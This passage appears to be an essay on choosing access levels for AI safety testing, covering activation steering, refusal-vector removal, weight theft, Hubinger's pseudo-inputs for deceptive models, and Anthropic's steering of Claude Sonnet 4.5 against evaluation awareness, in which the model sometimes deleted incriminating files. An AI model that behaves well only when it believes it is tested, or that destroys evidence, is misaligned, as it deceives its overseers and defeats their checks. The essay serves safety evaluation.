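If compliance takes an edit of length 8 and the best prompt so far has produced a change of length 2, the factor is 4. But nobody has established how large a factor would be enough, and the factor doesn't account for prompts that work by another mechanism.

At least for a text-only service, a better margin comes from letting testers use gradients and activations, which attackers can't see, but only to search for text prompts. This helps testers find more of the internal states that prompts can produce, without expanding the range of states they can produce. A customer could therefore trigger any failure the testers find by sending the same prompt. A failure found by steering always needs a further argument about whether it matters to customers.

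### Assuming that attackers will get the weights

Nobody can recall published weights, and a developer can't rule out theft. Judging every model as if attackers had its weights avoids having to predict whether they will be published or stolen. Che and colleagues name open, leaked and fine-tunable models as the cases in which tampering is a direct threat. They also note that Meta didn't mention tampering attacks in its published accounts of the safety testing it did before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3, although anyone could download both models once they were released.

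This standard seems too harsh for closed models. The developer gets no credit for refusals, filters or account bans, which may prevent most misuse. Almost any model with a dangerous ability would fail, however well its developer protected it.

One can answer this objection by weighing the chance of theft against the harm. If $H_{\text{API}}$ is the expected harm from customers, $p$ the chance that attackers obtain the weights and $H_{\text{weights}}$ the extra harm they would then cause, the total expected harm is

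$$H = H_{\text{API}} + p\,H_{\text{weights}}$$

Suppose $p$ is 2%. If attackers with the weights would do 100 times as much harm as customers do, theft contributes twice as much to the total as the API. If they would do the same amount of harm as customers, theft adds 2% to the API's contribution. Assuming full access to the weights therefore makes sense for catastrophic harms even when theft is unlikely, but it would be excessive for a model whose worst failure is an insulting reply. For an open release $p$ is 1, and this standard is the same as judging by the access attackers actually have.

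### Counting bad states that no attacker causes

A model might also enter a bad state because an honest user sends something unusual, or because of its own reasoning. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens that no user chose, and each one produces new activations. In these cases, the relevant question is how often the state occurs, rather than whether an attacker could find it.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) considers models that perform well in training but behave "unacceptably" on some input. Unacceptable behavior could include deception, for example, but not honest mistakes. A model might behave well only because it hasn't had enough processing time, or enough information about its situation, to identify a benefit from deceiving people.

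Ordinary testing offers limited reassurance against rare failures. Hubinger works through a simple case in which every use of the model has the same unknown probability $q$ of acceptable behaviour, and all values of $q$ are equally likely beforehand. After $m$ acceptable runs, the probability of at least one unacceptable action in $n$ further uses is

$$1 - \int_0^1 (m+1)\,q^{m}\,q^{n}\,dq = \frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

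After a million clean tests, the risk of at least one failure is about 1% over 10,000 uses but 91% over ten million. These estimates hold only if deployment looks exactly like testing, and a deceptive model would look for differences between the two.

Testers can instead look for inputs that make the model misbehave, but they can't construct all of them. Hubinger borrows an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody had factored at the time. Testers can't write that input, but the model could still receive it if somebody publishes the factors after its release.

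Christiano's solution is to let testers describe a situation without constructing it. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input and reports two conditions that Christiano sets for a useful kind:

- It must still be easy enough for the model to avoid unacceptable behaviour on every pseudo-input.
- If there is a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, the adversary must be able to find one easily.

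The two conditions trade off against each other, because allowing more descriptions makes the adversary's search easier and the model's task harder. Christiano would allow "an input that contains X", for example, but not "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". The second description already includes the bad behaviour, so no model could pass.

Edited activations can also serve as pseudo-inputs, and latent adversarial training uses them in roughly this way. Steering easily meets the condition about finding failures, but if the edit can be any size, it violates the condition about avoiding them, because a large enough edit can force any output. The refusal vector comes close to the kind of description Christiano excludes, because the tester measures what makes the model refuse, removes it, and then finds that the model no longer refuses.

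An obvious objection is that this standard may penalise a model for states that never occur. Training against them can also make the model less useful, as the small loss of general knowledge in the Llama-3 experiment with latent adversarial training suggests. Hubinger's answer is to weight each description $\alpha$ by how likely it is to apply in deployment:

$$P(\alpha)\times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid\alpha)$$

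A one-in-a-billion situation in which the model always misbehaves contributes $10^{-9}$. A one-in-a-thousand situation in which it misbehaves 1% of the time contributes $10^{-5}$, 10,000 times as much. This largely answers the objection in principle, but in practice somebody has to estimate the probabilities. Hubinger would leave that to a strengthened version of the model itself, with people involved at least at first, so the estimates would be only as trustworthy as that version.

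The probability of any one exact steered state is practically zero, so weighting exact states by probability would make every steering result irrelevant. The description is useful only if it covers a property that many states share.

### Anthropic's test of evaluation awareness

Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to change a property of this kind before releasing the model in September 2025. During safety tests, the model often said that the situation looked like a test, and it rarely did anything harmful when it said so. The researchers wanted to know whether it would behave just as well if it believed the situation was real.

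For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, researchers chose 14 vectors that seemed to represent the idea of a test or a fictional situation. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into components that people can often interpret. The other four came from pairs of short prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. The researchers steered the model away from each vector in turn, at every token position.

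The table shows the results for three sets of scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence.

| Scenarios | Unsteered: mentions a test | Unsteered: misbehaves | Steered: highest rate of misbehaviour | Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
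| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the 100 artificial temptations, every vector made the model mention tests less often. Most raised misbehaviour to between 1% and 5% or left it at zero. Ten random features of the same strength caused no misbehaviour, which suggests that the effect depends on the direction in which the model is disturbed. This control is weaker for the four vectors from pairs of prompts, because those vectors differed in length from the features.

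The 8–9% figure is the highest result among 14 vectors, and the researchers adjusted the steering strength to get large effects without garbling the text. The figure therefore probably overstates the effect of a typical vector. Mishra and colleagues also cite the 8% figure, but they attribute it to the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

Ordinary deployment would almost surely not produce the exact steered state, but it might weaken the model's impression that it is being tested without anybody editing its activations. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, from partway through training, provides some evidence for this. It mentioned tests less often and occasionally misbehaved without steering. Anthropic's researchers ran it 1,000 times. In the runs where it didn't mention a test, the activations of four test-related features predicted slightly better than chance whether it misbehaved.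 Anthropic has since reported that the internal representations of a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

However, steering may push the activations further than real use does. In one steered run, the model deleted incriminating files without first reasoning in writing about doing so. Anthropic notes that skipping this reasoning is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering, and that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning.

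For a vector $v$, researchers could compare $x\cdot v/\lVert v\rVert$ across activations $x$ from real conversations, unsteered tests and steered tests. If the values from real conversations were close to those from the steered tests, the 8–9% would be relevant to deployment. If they were closer to those from the unsteered tests, the steering would have overshot. Until somebody makes this comparison, the experiment is a good reason to doubt the unsteered result of 0%, but it doesn't show how often the deployed model misbehaves.

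This kind of steering is relevant to closed models, even though customers can't do it, because it imitates a situation that might arise without anyone steering the model. This argument is weaker for the refusal vector, because harm in the running example requires someone to ask for something harmful. There is usually an attacker, so their access matters.

### What the EU and developers require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) presents the code and lists its signatories. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have all published model weights, are not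 on the list. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in another way.

Mätzler (2026) reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on August 2, 2026, and sent companies its first formal requests for information on August 24.

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code requires developers to complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software others may build the model into and the computing power available to run it. The depth of the assessment should be proportionate to the risk.

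The code's third appendix is more specific about attackers. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers, tests must match both the abilities of likely misusers and the context in which people will use the model. The appendix lists fine-tuning as an example method. Under these provisions, the strength of testing depends on the expected deployment and on what plausible attackers could do, so no single access level is prescribed for every model.

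Developers must normally also bring in independent evaluators. According to the copy of Wikipedia's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, they may skip this if the model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if they can't appoint a qualified evaluator. Hurel and colleagues report that signatories promise these evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internals and to versions without safeguards. But the code doesn't define how much access is appropriate, so a developer and an evaluator could both follow it and still disagree about whether the evaluator may steer the model.

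Company frameworks often describe attackers by skill and resources. In September 2025, Anthropic used one category for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds cause catastrophic harm, and a higher one for models that could help sophisticated state-level actors. To conclude that a model fell below a category, Anthropic relied mainly on the model failing certain tests. Those failures are convincing only if the testers tried as hard as the attackers would to make the model succeed.

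An attacker's skill and resources don't determine their access. A state-level team might steal the weights or open an account, and a novice might download a model whose refusals someone else has removed. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss specified both the attacker's resources and their access, which is much more useful to a tester than a description of skill alone.

### The risk of giving testers more access

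Testing at a higher access level is riskier, because outside testers, or somebody who steals their credentials, could misuse the access. Hurel and colleagues rate these risks in a matrix for closed models. They developed it in three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all. Google supported the project. The table shows part of the matrix.

| Testers' access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
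|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and seeing outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues consider write access the riskiest overall. They rate getting past safeguards as a high risk for people who can only send queries and a medium one for people who can read internals. The ratings measure how much an attack depends on a type of access, not how often it would succeed. An attacker needs to send queries to get past safeguards, while reading internals only makes it easier to find ones that work.

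The matrix separates reading from writing, which fits the distinction between findable and reachable states. The three general access levels in the same report are less helpful here because the middle one includes both log probabilities and fine-tuning, and only fine-tuning enlarges the set of states an attacker can reach.

Hurel and colleagues stress that their ratings are only indicative. They also suggest ways to reduce the risks, such as isolated fine-tuning environments, systems that block exports, and credentials that expire automatically. A provider can therefore let outsiders steer a model on the provider's machines without giving them a copy. This makes testing with a margin practical for closed models, at least for a small number of vetted testers.

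### A procedure for choosing the level

None of the four standards suits every model and every harm, but a tester can combine them in five steps.

1. Name the internal state and the harm. Record the layer, the token positions and the size of the edit, and check what the model's answers actually contain. A missing refusal is not yet a harm.
2. List who has which kind of access now, and who could foreseeably get more. This includes customers of planned features, thieves and people who work for suppliers. If the harm needs no attacker, add honest users and the model's own reasoning to the list.
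3. For each access level, ask whether the state, or another one that is just as harmful, is reachable and then whether it is findable. Run the strongest available attack at that level, even if it has nothing to do with the original state. For a harm without an attacker, estimate how often the situation occurs.
4. Add a margin that grows with the severity of the harm.
5. Report the result for each access level separately, with the attack, its budget, the number of requests and the method of judging the answers.

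The size of the margin is a matter of judgement. The calculation of expected harm from theft suggests something like this for a closed model:

| Worst plausible harm | Margin beyond the actual access | If the model fails only within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as rude replies | None | Not applicable |
| Serious but limited, such as help with fraud | Text attacks that use gradients, and small edits to activations | Search longer for text attacks and monitor use more closely |
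| Catastrophic, such as help with a biological weapon | Full fine-tuning, as if attackers had the weights | Protect the weights much better, or don't build the model |

The last column matters because a failure within the margin shouldn't have the same consequences as one that customers can already cause. If a closed model becomes dangerous only when someone with its weights fine-tunes it, the developer might solve the problem with better security, but not with better refusals.

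### Verdicts for the running case

Suppose that the steered model in the running case gives usable answers to harmful requests.

If the company offers the model only through a text API, the steering result is not a vulnerability in that deployment, because customers can't reproduce the steered run. A text prompt might still get the same answers. Attackers can find such a prompt more easily if the company serves an unmodified public model, because they can search with gradients on their own copy.

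The company should therefore run a gradient-guided search for text prompts on its own copy of the model and report that as the main result. For the Llama model with latent adversarial training, it would report the single-digit success rates of known text attacks and list the 91% success rate under steering separately. If the search finds few prompts that work, the company can reasonably keep the service running and test again when better attacks appear.

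If customers can fine-tune the model, the company should treat the steering result as a vulnerability until its own tests show otherwise, because a few harmful examples may be enough to weaken the refusals. To test this, the company should submit both harmful training data and data that looks harmless to its real service, with all its checks switched on. It should then report how many of the resulting models pass the checks and still answer harmful requests. If a serious attempt produces none, the checks are working against known attacks, and the company can stop treating the steering result as a vulnerability in the service.

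If the company publishes the weights, the model is certainly vulnerable, because anyone can repeat the tester's edit. Its refusals may still stop casual misuse, but firmer refusal training probably won't hold for long against anyone willing to modify the model.

Whether the company should publish the model depends on what the answers contain. It should test the model with malicious fine-tuning and compare the result with existing open models. An ordinary model of this size would probably add little to what those models already provide, and the steering result would be no reason to withhold it. If the model could give substantially more information about biological weapons than existing open models, the company shouldn't publish it, because only the refusals would keep that information from users, and anyone could remove them.
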